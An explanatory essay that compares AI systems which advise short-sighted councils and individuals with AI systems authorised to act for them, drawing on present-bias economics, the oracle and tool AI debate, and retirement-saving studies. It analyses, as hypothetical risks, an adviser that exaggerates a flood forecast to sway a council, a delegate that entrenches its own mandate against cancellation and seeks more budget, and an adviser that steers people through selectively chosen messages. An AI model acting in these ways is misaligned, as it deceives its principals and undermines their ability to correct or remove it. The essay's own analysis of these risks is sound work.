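# Long-range AI advice versus long-range AI action for short-sighted decision-makers

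## What separates an AI that advises about the future from one that acts for it?

In long-range AI advice, an AI system works out the distant consequences of a decision for a person or institution that then makes the decision. In long-range AI action, the AI system has the authority to make the decision and carries it out. The choice between the two matters most when the people in charge are short-sighted. Governments put off maintenance and households put off saving, and an AI system that faithfully does what they ask will put these things off too.

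The *principal* is the person or body the AI works for. An *adviser* is an AI that forecasts or recommends and leaves the decision to the principal, while a *delegate* is an AI that the principal has authorized to decide and act. *Foresight* is the ability to predict distant consequences, whatever weight anyone puts on them. *Patience* is the weight a decision-maker puts on distant outcomes when choosing.

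A short-sighted decision-maker may lack either foresight or patience. An AI adviser can supply foresight. An AI delegate can also supply patience, because it decides using its own weighting of present and future outcomes. But delegation requires the decision-maker to give up the decision, and someone has to build an AI whose choices aim at outcomes decades away. The case for advice therefore depends on whether it changes the decision and whether an AI can produce it without long-run goals of its own. An adviser that doesn't change the decision is harmless but useless. If good advice requires an AI with long-run goals, using an adviser introduces much of the danger that people hoped to avoid by not appointing a delegate.

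### A council and its drains

A town council, for example, could pay £10 million this year for drainage works that would prevent £16 million of flood damage some years from now. Without discounting future savings, building leaves the town £6 million better off, but three different councils might still refuse.

One council has a bad forecast. It expects damage of 6, and nobody pays 10 to save 6.

Another has the right forecast and a strong preference for the present. Economists write such preferences with two numbers:

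Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

Here uₜ is the benefit or cost that arrives in period t, and Uₜ is the value of the whole stream, judged from that period. The factor δ is ordinary discounting, applied once for every period of delay. The factor β, when it is below 1, further discounts everything that isn't happening now, which economists call present bias. In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), David Laibson took the formula from Phelps and Pollak's 1968 model of how one generation weighs the welfare of the next, and used it to describe a conflict between a person's present and future selves.

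If δ = 1 and β = 0.5, the values that Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, used to build intuition in a lecture, the council now counts the benefit of 16 as 8. The cost of 10 is due today and counts in full, so the council does not build. A year earlier, both the cost and the benefit were in the future, so β halved both. The council compared 5 with 8 and planned to build, then changed its mind with no new information. This is time inconsistency, and ordinary discounting does not produce it. If β were 1 and a low δ had cut the benefit to 8, the council would refuse today and would also have refused a year ago, because the extra year shrinks cost and benefit in the same proportion.

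The remaining council ignores everything after the next election. The flood comes later than that, so every year the council weighs 10 against zero.

| Council | This year | A year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Expects damage of 6 | 10 against 6: does not build | 10 against 6: does not plan to |
| Expects 16, with β = 0.5 | 10 against 8: does not build | 5 against 8: plans to build |
| Counts nothing after the election | 10 against 0: does not build | 10 against 0: does not plan to |

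A patient delegate with an accurate forecast compares the drains' cost of 10 with the expected damage of 16 and builds in all three towns. Patience alone is not enough, because a perfectly patient delegate that expected damage of 6 would not build.

People do behave like the second council. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, recounted in Laibson's lecture, 74% of subjects chose fruit over chocolate for the following week, but 70% chose chocolate for the same day. A β of 0.5 is a fairly strong present bias, though. *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* pools 86 studies and puts the average β at 0.94 for money and 0.75 for other rewards. The council builds whenever β is above 0.625, so it would build at either average. Those figures come from individuals, many of them in experiments, and don't measure councils, which elections and budget rounds also make short-sighted.

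The first two councils show that a decision-maker can have patience without foresight, or foresight without patience. The misinformed council may be perfectly patient and still act as if it had no interest in the future. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) models this with decision-makers who put full weight on the future but can only estimate it, with estimates that get noisier with distance. A sensible person relies less on a noisy estimate and more on the usual value of such events. If that usual value is zero, the average estimate of a benefit u that lies t periods away is u/(1 + αt), where α is the variance of the noise added per period, divided by the variance of the events themselves. With α = 0.1, a value the paper uses for illustration, damage of 16 that is 17 years away is estimated at about 6 on average, which is the figure the misinformed council reached without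 any impatience.

Poor foresight and impatience look much alike from outside. A council that expects 6 and a council that expects 16 but gives it a weight of 0.375 both refuse at the same price. Gabaix and Laibson cite a study of monkeys that seemed to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract on-screen task, but hardly at all when the same task looked like foraging. Presumably only their understanding of the task had changed. The model does suggest two ways to distinguish the cases. People who merely have poor foresight act more patiently when they get better information, and they don't want to restrict their own future choices.

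Foresight can also exist without patience. Laibson's lecture describes a smoker who knows she won't quit next week and wishes she would. Software can be a purer example, since a flood model can compute river levels for 2060 without giving any weight to whether the town stays dry.

### From a forecast to an executed plan

"Advice" covers a lot of ground. It helps to sort designs by what the AI hands over.

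1. **An unconditional forecast.** The AI predicts what will happen, full stop. If it puts the chance that the council builds at one in four, its expected damage is 12. The number is right and not much use, since it mixes the flood with a guess about the council's own behaviour.
2. **A forecast for each option.** Damage of 16 without the works, none with them. The council can now compare.
3. **A recommendation.** "Build."
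4. **A full plan awaiting approval.** Contractor, loan schedule, road closures, perhaps the order in which to bring the matter before committees. The council votes yes or no.
5. **An executed plan.** The AI signs the contract.

Only the last of these requires delegating to the AI, and that may be the distinction that matters in law. In practice, much changes before that point. The first two items require only foresight. A recommendation also depends on someone's level of patience, because "build" follows from the forecast only after the future has been given a weight. The correct recommendation is not to build at the council's own β of 0.5, but to build at a β of 1. An adviser that makes a recommendation has therefore taken a position on how much the future counts, whether or not anyone chose that position deliberately. By the time the AI hands over a full plan, it has made hundreds of small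 choices that the council will never review individually.

### Oracles and tools

The idea of a powerful AI that only answers questions predates the systems that now make it practical. Researchers call such an AI an *oracle*, a name that LessWrong's *Oracle AI* entry credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The term describes a limit on what the system may do, so an oracle can provide anything on the list above except the last item.

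Bostrom (2005), a mailing-list message titled *Re: Passive AI*, gives an early account. Bostrom thought it easier to specify the goal of answering a question within limits than the goal of remaking the world as humanity would want it. His example was a machine that finds the most accurate answer it can in five seconds, using only certain circuits and sources, and prints ten pages. Before launching anything that acts, people could ask a superintelligence to forecast what would happen under each of their options. Michael Wilson, to whom Bostrom was replying, had already warned that an oracle asked for a plan gets to optimise the world "by using you as intermediary".

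Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom treated oracles more fully in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), which reviewed methods for controlling them and found considerable difficulties even with so narrow a design. Armstrong continued this work in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), which describes two restricted versions, one that earns reward only when nobody reads its answer and another that can only choose from a fixed list. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) repeats the 2012 warning that isolation protects users very little if the oracle's aims conflict with theirs.

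In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He criticised the institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, for overlooking the difference between a *tool* and an agent. His model for a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. He wrote the contrast as two short programs. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P. The agent then executes A, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely results of A and of the alternatives.

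Karnofsky argued that a tool has no goal that could give it a reason to mislead anyone. He distinguished it from the oracles he had read about, which were agents in a box with a goal that their builders either restrained by force or designed with great care.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute answered that the second step hides most of the problem. To produce a useful summary of a very complicated calculation, he pointed out, the program must select from a vast number of possible summaries by some measure. If that measure is how well the user ends up understanding the world, the program is modelling the user and choosing outputs for their effect on the user's mind. A false summary can score higher than a true one if the measure is how good the final outcome is.

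Suppose the adviser scores its reports by whether the town ends up dry, and the council has β = 0.5. The council halves the forecast, so a truthful 16 counts as 8 and falls short of the 10 needed, while a false 21 counts as 10.5 and succeeds. A patient adviser without authority therefore has a reason to exaggerate that neither a pure forecaster nor a delegate would have.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes oracles and tools from two kinds of AI that act: genies, which carry out one command and wait for the next, and sovereigns, which pursue an open-ended mandate. *Superintelligence 15*, from an online reading group, summarises the scheme. Bostrom sided more with Yudkowsky on tools. According to *Superintelligence 16*, the group's next instalment, Bostrom argued that a strong enough search process is more or less a goal.

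Karnofsky seems right that step two, execution, can be separated from step one, calculation, and this has become more important since. With today's language models, step two usually sits in the *scaffold*, the ordinary code that calls the model and decides what to do with its output. The same model can answer a question in a chat window or, with different code around it, send an email and move money. Removing the execution step is easy, and anyone who can read the code can check that it has been removed. Karnofsky's assumption about step one fits these models less well. He pictured a calculation that programmers had written and could inspect, but training produces the inside of a language model, and nobody can simply read off whether it contains a goal. There is also commercial pressure to put the execution step back, which Steve Byrnes discussed in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*.

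### Why long-run goals worry people

An AI delegate that maintains the drains needs an objective that reaches decades ahead. Safety researchers are wary of almost any such objective because of *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of very different final goals to require the same intermediate steps. An agent is more likely to achieve nearly any goal if it continues to exist, keeps that goal and controls more resources. *Institutional AI* (2026) gives the standard example, in which a system whose only goal is to compute digits of π still has a reason to acquire unlimited hardware and remove threats to itself.

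In the more modest drainage version, a delegate has the objective of minimising flood damage until 2060. A newly elected council might cancel its mandate, which would raise the expected damage. Making the mandate hard to cancel therefore serves the objective, and so does getting a bigger budget, even though the objective mentions neither elections nor budgets.

The reach of this argument is disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are often made together. From weakest to strongest, they are that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents will in fact pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad notes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he does not rob banks because he has other values too. He argues that the leading defences, informal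 and mathematical, do not establish the strongest claim. Part of his evidence is that GPT-4o, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, refused when he suggested giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is thin support, because a good answer to a hypothetical question shows that a model can recognise a bad plan but is weaker evidence of what it would do over months of work with real authority. His distinction is more convincing, but it leaves the council's worry mostly intact, because a delegate that quietly entrenches its own mandate is a problem for a town even if it never threatens humanity.

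Nearly every step on the list of convergent steps gives up something now for a later benefit, which is why researchers have proposed a short horizon as protection. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where a system learns from scores on its actions, training favours the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected future reward, with a discount factor γ applied at each further step. Setting γ to zero leaves only the immediate reward. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) prove that, in their set-up, an agent with this objective has an incentive to control its present situation and reward but not later ones, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control them all. The result concerns what training rewards, and they note that a model might still pick up long-range schemes from somewhere else.

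The protection has a drawback. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that a short-sighted agent leaves its user responsible for avoiding long-term harm. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a naive version of the protection may produce agents that cannot plan for the long term. For most users that is an inconvenience, but for the council that ignores everything after the election, it leaves the original problem in place, because neither the council nor its agent considers the long term.

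An oracle might escape this, because a goal and a forecast can have different horizons. Rubi and Johannes, two researchers mentored by Evan Hubinger, define a short-sighted oracle as one that treats each prediction in isolation and aims only to make that one accurate. The prediction can still be about 2060, so such a system could forecast far ahead without pursuing any long-term goal. Designs such as Scientist AI, a proposed predictor without goals of its own, are meant to do the same. Rubi and Johannes think this short-sightedness is "quite likely necessary" for a safe oracle. They find it plausible that ordinary training produces it by default, but they know of no way to make it more likely.

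## Which kinds of short-sightedness can advice correct?

A true forecast changes a decision only if the decision-makers previously believed something else and care about the difference. Whether an adviser can help a short-sighted council therefore depends on why the council is short-sighted. It may not know the consequences of its choices. It may know them but have a settled preference for the near term, or a present bias. Its members' incentives may also end at an election or a bonus date, before a flood happens.

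### The same forecast in four towns

Suppose an adviser correctly tells four councils that drains costing £10 million will prevent £16 million of damage. The council with a settled preference has a β of 1, and its ordinary discounting halves the value of the prevented damage relative to the cost, no matter when it is asked.

| Why the council refuses | Today, with a forecast of 16 | Damage at which it would build today | A year earlier, with the same forecast |
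|---|---|---|---|
| It expected damage of 6 | 10 against 16: builds | Above 10 | Plans to build |
| Settled preference that halves the benefit | 10 against 8: refuses | Above 20 | Refuses |
| Present bias, β = 0.5 | 10 against 8: refuses | Above 20 | 5 against 8: plans to build |
| Counts nothing after the election | 10 against 0: refuses | No amount is enough | 10 against 0: refuses |

Only the ignorant council changes its mind today. Real councils are probably mixtures, though, which makes advice more promising. Suppose a council expects damage of 6 and has a β of 0.75, the average that pooled studies found for rewards other than money. Once it has the right forecast, it counts 16 as 12 and builds, because its present bias is too weak to change the decision at these prices.

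The council with a settled preference is harder to call mistaken. If the flood is 17 years away, halving its weight means discounting it by about 4% a year, which few people would call reckless. Economists have long argued about such discounting. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) cites Jevons's view that sensible people discount the future only because it is uncertain, and Ramsey's view that all dates should have equal weight. Strotz objected that equal weights become meaningless when a limited stock has to last for endless generations. He also said that strict childhood training must have changed the tastes of anyone who found all discounting for remoteness foolish.

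Strotz seems right that when one person is spending their own money, there may be no error for an adviser to correct. A council's case is less clear, because some of the people who will be flooded are children or haven't moved to the town yet, and they had no say in the discount rate. An adviser can't use a forecast to prove the council's preference wrong, but it can point out that these people weren't consulted and show the council what its rate implies for other decisions.

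A forecast can also fail to change a decision because the decision-maker's incentives end too early. Council members may care about 2060 but gain no votes by preventing a flood that would happen after they leave office. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit is in much the same position. A forecast can still help if residents read it and vote against councillors who ignore it, because the councillors then have an electoral reason to prevent some of the future damage.

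Strotz described a family that resembles a series of governments. Each year the oldest brother divides the income from an estate and then dies. Each head of the family weighs the brothers' welfare differently, so he may want to undo his predecessor's plan. The current head can set up an irrevocable trust, or favour the brothers he prefers while he still can.

Advice has a similar opportunity with a council near the end of its term. If the drainage contract requires no payment until after the election, the council counts both the cost and the benefit as zero, so its members have no electoral reason to sign or to refuse. The next council inherits the bill of 10, and it has a reason to cancel the contract if the flood would come after its own election too.

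### Advice a year early

Advice can help the present-biased council most if it comes before the bill arrives. Strotz showed that someone who chooses the best spending plan for the years ahead, and is free to reconsider it later, will generally follow it only if they discount the future at one constant rate, as the council with a settled preference does. This is true even if everything turns out as expected.

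People who don't notice that they keep changing their minds about their plans become what Strotz called spendthrifts. Those who do notice can either choose only among plans they will follow, or make a commitment, which is an arrangement that removes or penalises a later change of mind. Strotz had his own salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest he could have used.

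The council could sign its drainage contract a year ahead, with a cancellation fee. When the year is up, building is worth 8 − 10 = −2 million pounds to the council, so any fee above £2 million that is due immediately will hold it to the plan. If the fee is due a year later, β halves it too, so it must exceed £4 million.

The forecast is essential to this. If the council had expected damage of 6, it would have compared 5 with 3 a year ahead and not signed the contract. Good advice and a contract can together produce the patient decision without a patient AI making it.

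Strotz thought the main puzzle was why people don't commit more often. His explanation was that tastes and opportunities change in ways people can't predict, so they give something up to keep their options open. A reliable forecaster should make commitment less risky by reducing some of that uncertainty, although it can't remove the chance that the town will need the £10 million for a hospital. Strotz also thought that an informed person could divide resources among future dates about as well as the state could, as long as all the dates were roughly a couple of years away or more. That is a useful rule for timing advice, but budget cycles tend to make it hard to follow.

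None of this helps a principal that doesn't know its own bias. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin compared *sophisticated* people, who foresee their future self-control problems, with *naive* people, who expect to behave well later. Only sophisticated people want to restrict their future choices, because naive people see no need to.

Naivety can make even a small bias expensive. Suppose a council has a β of 0.9, and each year of delay causes £1 million of extra damage. Building now is worth −10 + 0.9 × 16 = 4.4, while building next year is worth 0.9 × (16 − 10 − 1) = 4.5. The council waits, sincerely intending to build next year, when it will face the same comparison. After six years, it has lost the whole £6 million that the drains would have gained. A council that foresaw its own bias would delay by one year at most, because it would see that waiting two years is worth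 only 3.6. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove more generally that when costs are immediate, an arbitrarily small present bias can severely harm naive people, but a small bias does only small harm to sophisticated ones.

This council needs a forecast of its own behaviour. It already knows about the flood, but it doesn't know that it won't build next year either. An adviser with the minutes of the last six budget meetings could make a good case for that. There is some evidence that people can learn to predict their own behaviour. *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation* (Balzer and Young, 2026) cites an experiment in which participants overestimated how much effort they would make later, then became less naive after observing what they did. It also cites a study of payday loans in which only the least experienced quarter of borrowers underestimated how much they would borrow in future. But subscribers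 systematically fail to cancel services they no longer value, perhaps because each charge is too small to be worth watching.

People can also put off learning about their own lack of self-control. Christensen and Murooka (2019), in *Procrastination and Learning about Self-Control*, model a person who can learn about their future self-control by spending one period, and possibly some money, on it. When learning is worthwhile, a time-consistent person always does it, but a time-inconsistent person may keep postponing it. An adviser that raises the subject unprompted might prevent some of this delay, which is a point against oracles that only answer the questions people ask.

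An adviser also can't tell which kind of short-sightedness a principal has by asking whether they want to commit themselves in advance. Gabaix and Laibson's model suggests that people whose only problem is poor foresight don't want commitments, but neither do present-biased people who don't recognize their bias. More broadly, Ericson and Laibson argue that people can put heavy weight on the present without wanting commitment.

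*How to Guide a Present-Biased Agent Through Prescribed Tasks?* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which no forecast can help, because the person already knows how much effort every project takes. Alice, a doctoral student, has to complete a series of projects. The first takes 6 units of effort. After that she can do three projects of 2 units each, or do one of 1 unit and then finish with either a single project of 6 units or a pair of 3 and 7. Her β is 1/3, so she counts the effort of the next project in full and that of all later ones at a third.

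At first she plans to take the cheapest route, which costs 12 in total. After the initial project, the rest of that route seems to cost her 2 + 4/3 = 3⅓, while the route that starts with the project costing 1 seems to cost 1 + 6/3 = 3, so she switches. The single project left on her new route now counts in full, at 6, while another route seems to cost 3 + 7/3 = 5⅓, so she switches again and ends up paying 17.

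Her supervisor, Bob, can bring this down to 13 by deleting the pair of projects costing 3 and 7. If he also removed the three projects costing 2 each, Alice would give up before starting, because the only remaining route would seem to cost 8⅓ and she counts her reward of 24 for finishing as 8. The route through those three projects keeps her in the programme, even though she will never complete it. Belova and colleagues prove that finding the right options to delete is computationally hard in general. Deleting projects also goes beyond advice, since Bob is controlling what Alice can choose. She could ask him to do it, but only if she already suspected what she would do otherwise.

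### When the exact number does harm

Another way to help a present-biased person who can't make a commitment is to tell them less. *Information Nudges and Self-Control* (Mariotti, Schweizer and colleagues, 2022) works out how much information to withhold from someone deciding whether to consume something pleasant that may be harmful.

The person makes this choice on two dates, 0 and 1. Consuming gives a pleasure worth 1 immediately. With probability θ, it also causes a cost C two periods later. The person doesn't know θ, but the adviser does. Writing x₀ and x₁ for the two choices, with 1 for consuming and 0 for abstaining, the person at date 0 values the whole plan at:

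U₀ = x₀ + βδx₁ − βδ²θCx₀ − βδ³θCx₁

On either date, the person deciding compares a pleasure of 1 now with a discounted expected cost of βδ²θC. They abstain if their estimate of θ is above the point where the two are equal:

tₐ = 1/(βδ²C)

Now take the view from date 0 of consuming on both dates. The pleasure is worth 1 + βδ, because tomorrow's pleasure is also in the future. The expected cost is βδ²θC(1 + δ). Never consuming is better than consuming twice if θ is above:

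tₕ = tₐ × (1 + βδ)/(1 + δ)

With present bias, tₕ is lower than tₐ. Anyone who knows that their risk lies between the two will consume on both dates, although at date 0 they would rather never consume than consume on both. They most want to consume today and abstain tomorrow, but tomorrow they will find the same plan attractive again.

In Mariotti and colleagues' example, β = 1/2, δ = 1 and C = 3, so tₕ = 1/2 and tₐ = 2/3. Suppose the adviser tells someone that their risk is exactly 0.6. The expected cost of consuming is 1.8, which present bias halves to 0.9. This is less than the benefit of 1, so the person consumes, and does so again on the next date. Valued at date 0, consuming twice yields 1.5 − 1.8 = −0.3, while abstaining twice would have yielded zero.

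Suppose instead that risks in the population are spread evenly up to 1, and the adviser says only that this person's risk is at least 1/2. The person infers an average risk of 3/4. The expected loss is 2.25, but the person counts only half of it, 1.125, and still abstains. The vaguer message is true, and it leaves the person better off by their own standards.

It works because the person with a risk of 0.6 is in a group with people whose risks are much higher. People with risks below 1/2 get no warning and consume, which is right for them by the date-0 standard. The model's formulas give the following average payoffs at date 0 for three populations. The last column shows the payoffs if people could bind themselves.

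| Range of risks | No information | Exact risk | Warning at 1/2 or above | Exact risk and commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.333 | 0.375 | 0.417 |
| 0.3 to 1 | −0.450 | 0.026 | 0.086 | 0.145 |
| 0.4 to 1 | 0.000 | −0.044 | 0.025 | 0.089 |

When risks run from 0.4 to 1, exact information is worse than none. A person who knows nothing assumes a risk of 0.7 and abstains. With exact information, people whose risk is below 1/2 consume and gain from it, but people whose risk is between 1/2 and 2/3 also give in and consume, and their losses outweigh the others' gains.

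A person in this position has good reason not to ask. Carrillo and Mariotti (2000) showed this in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* for someone who can learn about the harm without effort or expense but can't commit to future behaviour. In some equilibria, the person stops learning early to keep a belief that helps them resist temptation. In all such equilibria, they are better off at every date than in the equilibrium where they learn everything.

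An adviser shouldn't assume that everyone who prefers not to know is exercising self-discipline. In an experiment reported in *Strategic Self-Ignorance* (Thunström, Nordström and colleagues, 2016), 58% of subjects ignored free information about calories, and at-risk subjects ate significantly more as a result. They seem to have used their ignorance as an excuse for eating.

If the bias is stronger, even the best warning can't protect everyone. With β = 0.4 and risks spread evenly from 0 to 1, tₕ rises to about 0.58 and tₐ to about 0.83. A warning to everyone above 0.58 would imply an average risk of 0.79, which is too low to make anyone abstain. The adviser has to warn only people above 0.67, so that their average risk reaches 0.83. People between 0.58 and 0.67, including the person at 0.6, get no warning and consume to their own harm. Mariotti and colleagues describe these people as sacrificed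 for the credibility of the warning to others, and suggest that alcohol warnings aimed at pregnant women have this structure, since many other people would also do better to drink less.

### Choosing a message by its effect

The model is about consumer warnings, but it suggests, uncomfortably, that the most helpful AI adviser for a present-biased person without a means of commitment chooses its message by predicting what the person will do after hearing it. An adviser that simply reports what it knows would say 0.6 regardless of how the person would respond.

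Yudkowsky objected to tool AI because it would involve this sort of selection, but here a kind and well-informed doctor would do the same. The selection doesn't require lying. The adviser that told the council to expect damage of 21 relied on the council believing a false number, and a council that discovered the habit would learn to discount the adviser's forecasts. In Mariotti and colleagues' model, people can't be fooled on average, so the adviser has to use true statements, but it can still be quite effective.

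The same method works for getting drains built. If an adviser serves many towns whose expected damage is spread evenly between 16 and 28, it can put them all in one "serious" category. A council with β = 0.5 that learns only its category expects damage of 22, counts that as 11, and builds. If the adviser had told the council that its own figure was 16, it would have counted that as 8 and refused.

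Three assumptions carry most of the weight in this result, and each is doubtful for real advisers.

**The adviser knows β.** If the adviser is wrong about β, a warning can do more harm than telling people their exact risk. Suppose the adviser assumes a β of 0.5 and warns everyone whose risk is above 1/2, but the true value of β is 0.4. The warning implies an average risk of 0.75, which people now count as a cost of only 0.9, so everyone ignores it. That includes people whose risk is 0.95, who would have abstained if the adviser had given them the exact number.

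Mariotti and colleagues consider uncertainty about β and find that a traffic-light system is often best when a population contains people with strong and weak self-control. A red warning stops everybody, while a yellow one stops only people with more self-control. If the two groups are not different enough, helping one can mean sacrificing part of the other. When self-control varies continuously, and under some conditions on how it varies, the best policy gives exact information up to a cutoff and a single red warning above it. So the best policy is a good deal more candid when the adviser is less sure how much self-control someone has. An AI that talks to someone every day might estimate their β quite well, but that would also make it better at steering them.

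**The person and the adviser start with the same beliefs, and the adviser controls what the person learns.** The warning works because its recipient correctly infers that warned people have an average risk of 3/4. Someone who thinks that most warned people have a risk just above 1/2 will infer a lower average and carry on. Mariotti and colleagues say that the best message may take a different form without shared beliefs.

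Control over information seems even less realistic. On the second date, the person who received the warning has good reason to ask for the exact figure, because it might be below 2/3 and permit some enjoyment. For the warning to remain effective, the adviser and every other AI system the person could ask must refuse to answer.

*Acquiring irrelevant information as a commitment* (Kitano and Yanagita, 2026) studies a related problem. A voter wants to judge a candidate on policy but expects to be swayed later by scandals, so the voter filters their own news in advance. An unpredictable source may then leak further information. Drawing on earlier work by Dworczak and Pavan, the paper shows that filtering cannot raise the voter's guaranteed worst-case payoff above what full disclosure gives. Filtering may still help when the leaks are mild, but the worst case seems rather likely for a council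 whose forecasts are public documents.

**The adviser is benevolent.** If risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is again 1/2, an adviser acting for the person at date 0 warns people whose risk is 1/2 or higher. A health authority that wants to minimize consumption can start warning at 1/3, but this will also deter some people who would be better off consuming by the date-0 standard.

A lobbyist who wants as much consumption as possible can do real damage when risks run from 0.4 to 1. Without any information, everybody in that population abstains. If the lobbyist warns only people above about 0.93, everyone else, nearly nine people in ten, infers an average risk just under 2/3 and consumes, even though the lobbyist has told each of them the truth. Mariotti and colleagues note that a policymaker who overlooks self-control problems may mistake such a label for a health measure. To find out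 which of these three an adviser was working for, an inspector would have to examine the rule that decides who hears what, because checking the adviser's statements for accuracy would not reveal it.

This problem can be partly avoided, because only choosing the cutoff of 1/2, not applying it, requires predicting how people will react. A person who knows their own weakness can tell the adviser in advance, "Just tell me whether it's above a half," and ordinary code can then reduce the forecast to a yes or no. Because the person has chosen the message for its effect on themselves, the AI system needs no model of the person and no stake in what they do. It does need to keep to the rule when the same person asks for the exact number the next day, which is a small commitment.

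Larger-scale commitment removes the adviser's reason to be vague. Mariotti and colleagues state that full information is best for a person who can commit, and the last column of the table shows by how much. The person at 0.6 would consume today, bind themselves to abstain tomorrow, and get a payoff of 0.1 instead of −0.3 or zero. This fits Strotz's observation that people who bind themselves tend to schedule the austerity for later. O'Donoghue and Rabin prefer to judge by long-run preferences, which ignore the extra weight on the present. By that standard, the person at 0.6 should not consume on either date, and the line falls at 1/3 instead of 1/2. Even a benevolent adviser therefore has to decide whether to serve the person's current preferences or their long-run ones.

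A council can usually sign contracts and set money aside, so it needs a vague adviser less than a smoker who has no way to commit to quitting. If it knows its own bias, it can ask for the exact forecast early and bind itself. Delegating the decision is another form of commitment, with further risks. A naive principal, who doesn't know their own bias, is a harder case because they will refuse the contract. The coarse warning would still work on them, because in this model each day's choice doesn't depend on what the person expects to do tomorrow. But they would see no reason to accept less than the exact forecast, so the adviser would have to withhold it without their agreement.

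## How much do forecasts change what people and governments do?

A forecast should help people who didn't know what was coming, and do much less for people who knew but cared more about the present. Retirement saving is a good test of this because the benefit is decades away and employers keep exact records of contributions. Some employers also enrol staff in a savings plan unless they object, which is close to delegation. Researchers can measure its effects in the same kind of accounts as the effects of advice.

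### A brochure about retirement

In *What Will My Account Really Be Worth?*, Goda, Manchester and Sojourner (2012) ran a test with 16,881 University of Minnesota employees to see whether a forecast would lead them to put more into a voluntary retirement account. Nearly all of them already had a compulsory pension, and about a quarter were using the voluntary account.

The researchers randomly divided the university's departments into four groups. The control group received nothing. The planning group got a brochure with general information about saving and a step-by-step guide to signing up. The balance group's brochure also showed how much various extra contributions would add to the account by retirement, and the income group's brochure added the yearly income this money would buy. The income group therefore had a forecast for each option, in neutral wording that didn't urge anyone to save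 more.

Over the next six months, 5.3% of the income group changed their contributions, against 4.1% of the control group. That is one extra person making a change for roughly every 80 brochures. Averaged over everyone, including those who changed nothing, saving rose by $85 a year more in the income group than in the control group. Saving in the control group rose by $83, so the brochure doubled a small increase. But the few people in the income group who changed their contributions made large changes, adding about $1,150 a year more than those in the control group who changed theirs.

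The projections can't account for all of the $85. *Do Income Projections Affect Retirement Saving?* (Goda, Manchester and Sojourner, 2013), a short summary of the experiment, reports gains of $36 in the planning group and $60 in the balance group, neither significantly different from zero. So the projections added about $49 to what the planning material achieved alone, and that difference isn't statistically significant either. The guide to filling in the forms may have produced a good part of the increase.

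In a follow-up survey, employees rated their own attitudes and habits. The income brochure's effect was $208 smaller for each standard deviation increase in agreement that a person has to live "pretty much for today", $233 smaller for each standard deviation increase in putting off thinking about retirement, and $320 larger for each standard deviation increase in following through on plans. Financial literacy made no detectable difference. This roughly matches the theory, since the forecast did least for people who strongly preferred the present or tended to procrastinate. But only 22% of employees answered, they rated themselves, and they had reacted to the brochures more strongly than their colleagues. People who struggled to pay their bills also responded less to the brochure, which may have been a sensible choice.

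The oddest result came from the example contributions printed under the charts. Goda and colleagues drew the same bars for everyone in the balance and income groups, but some people saw examples of $50, $100 and $250 per pay period, while others saw $100, $200 and $500. The larger examples raised saving by $104 a year, more than the entire brochure did relative to the control group. Varying the assumed investment return between 3% and 7%, which makes a big difference to a real forecast, had no detectable effect. An AI adviser picks illustrative numbers in almost every answer, and it could easily move people this way without anyone intending it.

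A forecast about someone's own situation may change behavior more. In a large field experiment, Bucher-Koenen, Hackethal and colleagues (2023) gave people a digital tool that gathered all their pension claims into one simple overview, then tracked their saving in bank records (*Disparities in financial literacy, pension planning, and saving behavior*). Saving rose on average, especially among people with less financial literacy, whose earlier forecasts were most likely to be wrong.

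### Enrolling people by default

Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American company that started enrolling new employees in its retirement plan automatically but let them opt out. Participation was 86% among the new employees, compared with 49% among similar employees who had to sign up themselves, though the company hadn't given either group a better forecast.

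Randomised evidence from Afghanistan supports this. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) randomly assigned employees to different versions of a savings account linked to their salary. Automatic enrolment raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as adding 50% to whatever people saved. After further experiments, they attributed the effect largely to present bias and the mental effort of thinking through the alternatives. So procrastination, which seems to have weakened the brochure in Minnesota, is a large part of what makes a default strong, because people put off opting out as well as signing up.

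Higher participation in savings plans does not necessarily make people much wealthier. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) compared about 62,000 employees who joined nine American firms in the year after an automatic policy began with about 56,000 who joined in the year before. Some firms introduced automatic enrolment, some introduced automatic escalation, which raises a person's contribution each year unless they object, and some introduced both. Extrapolating from employees' first year suggests that these policies raise saving by 2.6% of income, but the estimate falls to 0.6% after allowing for what happens later.

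Several things reduce the gain in saving. Employees without automatic enrolment gradually sign up on their own. In a wider group of 21 plans, only 43% of employees accepted their first scheduled increase, and 29% accepted the third. Many people leave before they have earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, and departing employees withdraw 42% of their balances as cash. Nine firms are a small sample, but *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) found much the same with data from more than 100 American plans and a representative British panel. The gains shrank considerably between 12 and 36 months, and the average increase in saving was modest, although savings became markedly less unequal. Reuter, in a review of workplace retirement plans, adds that people finance some of the extra saving with debt.

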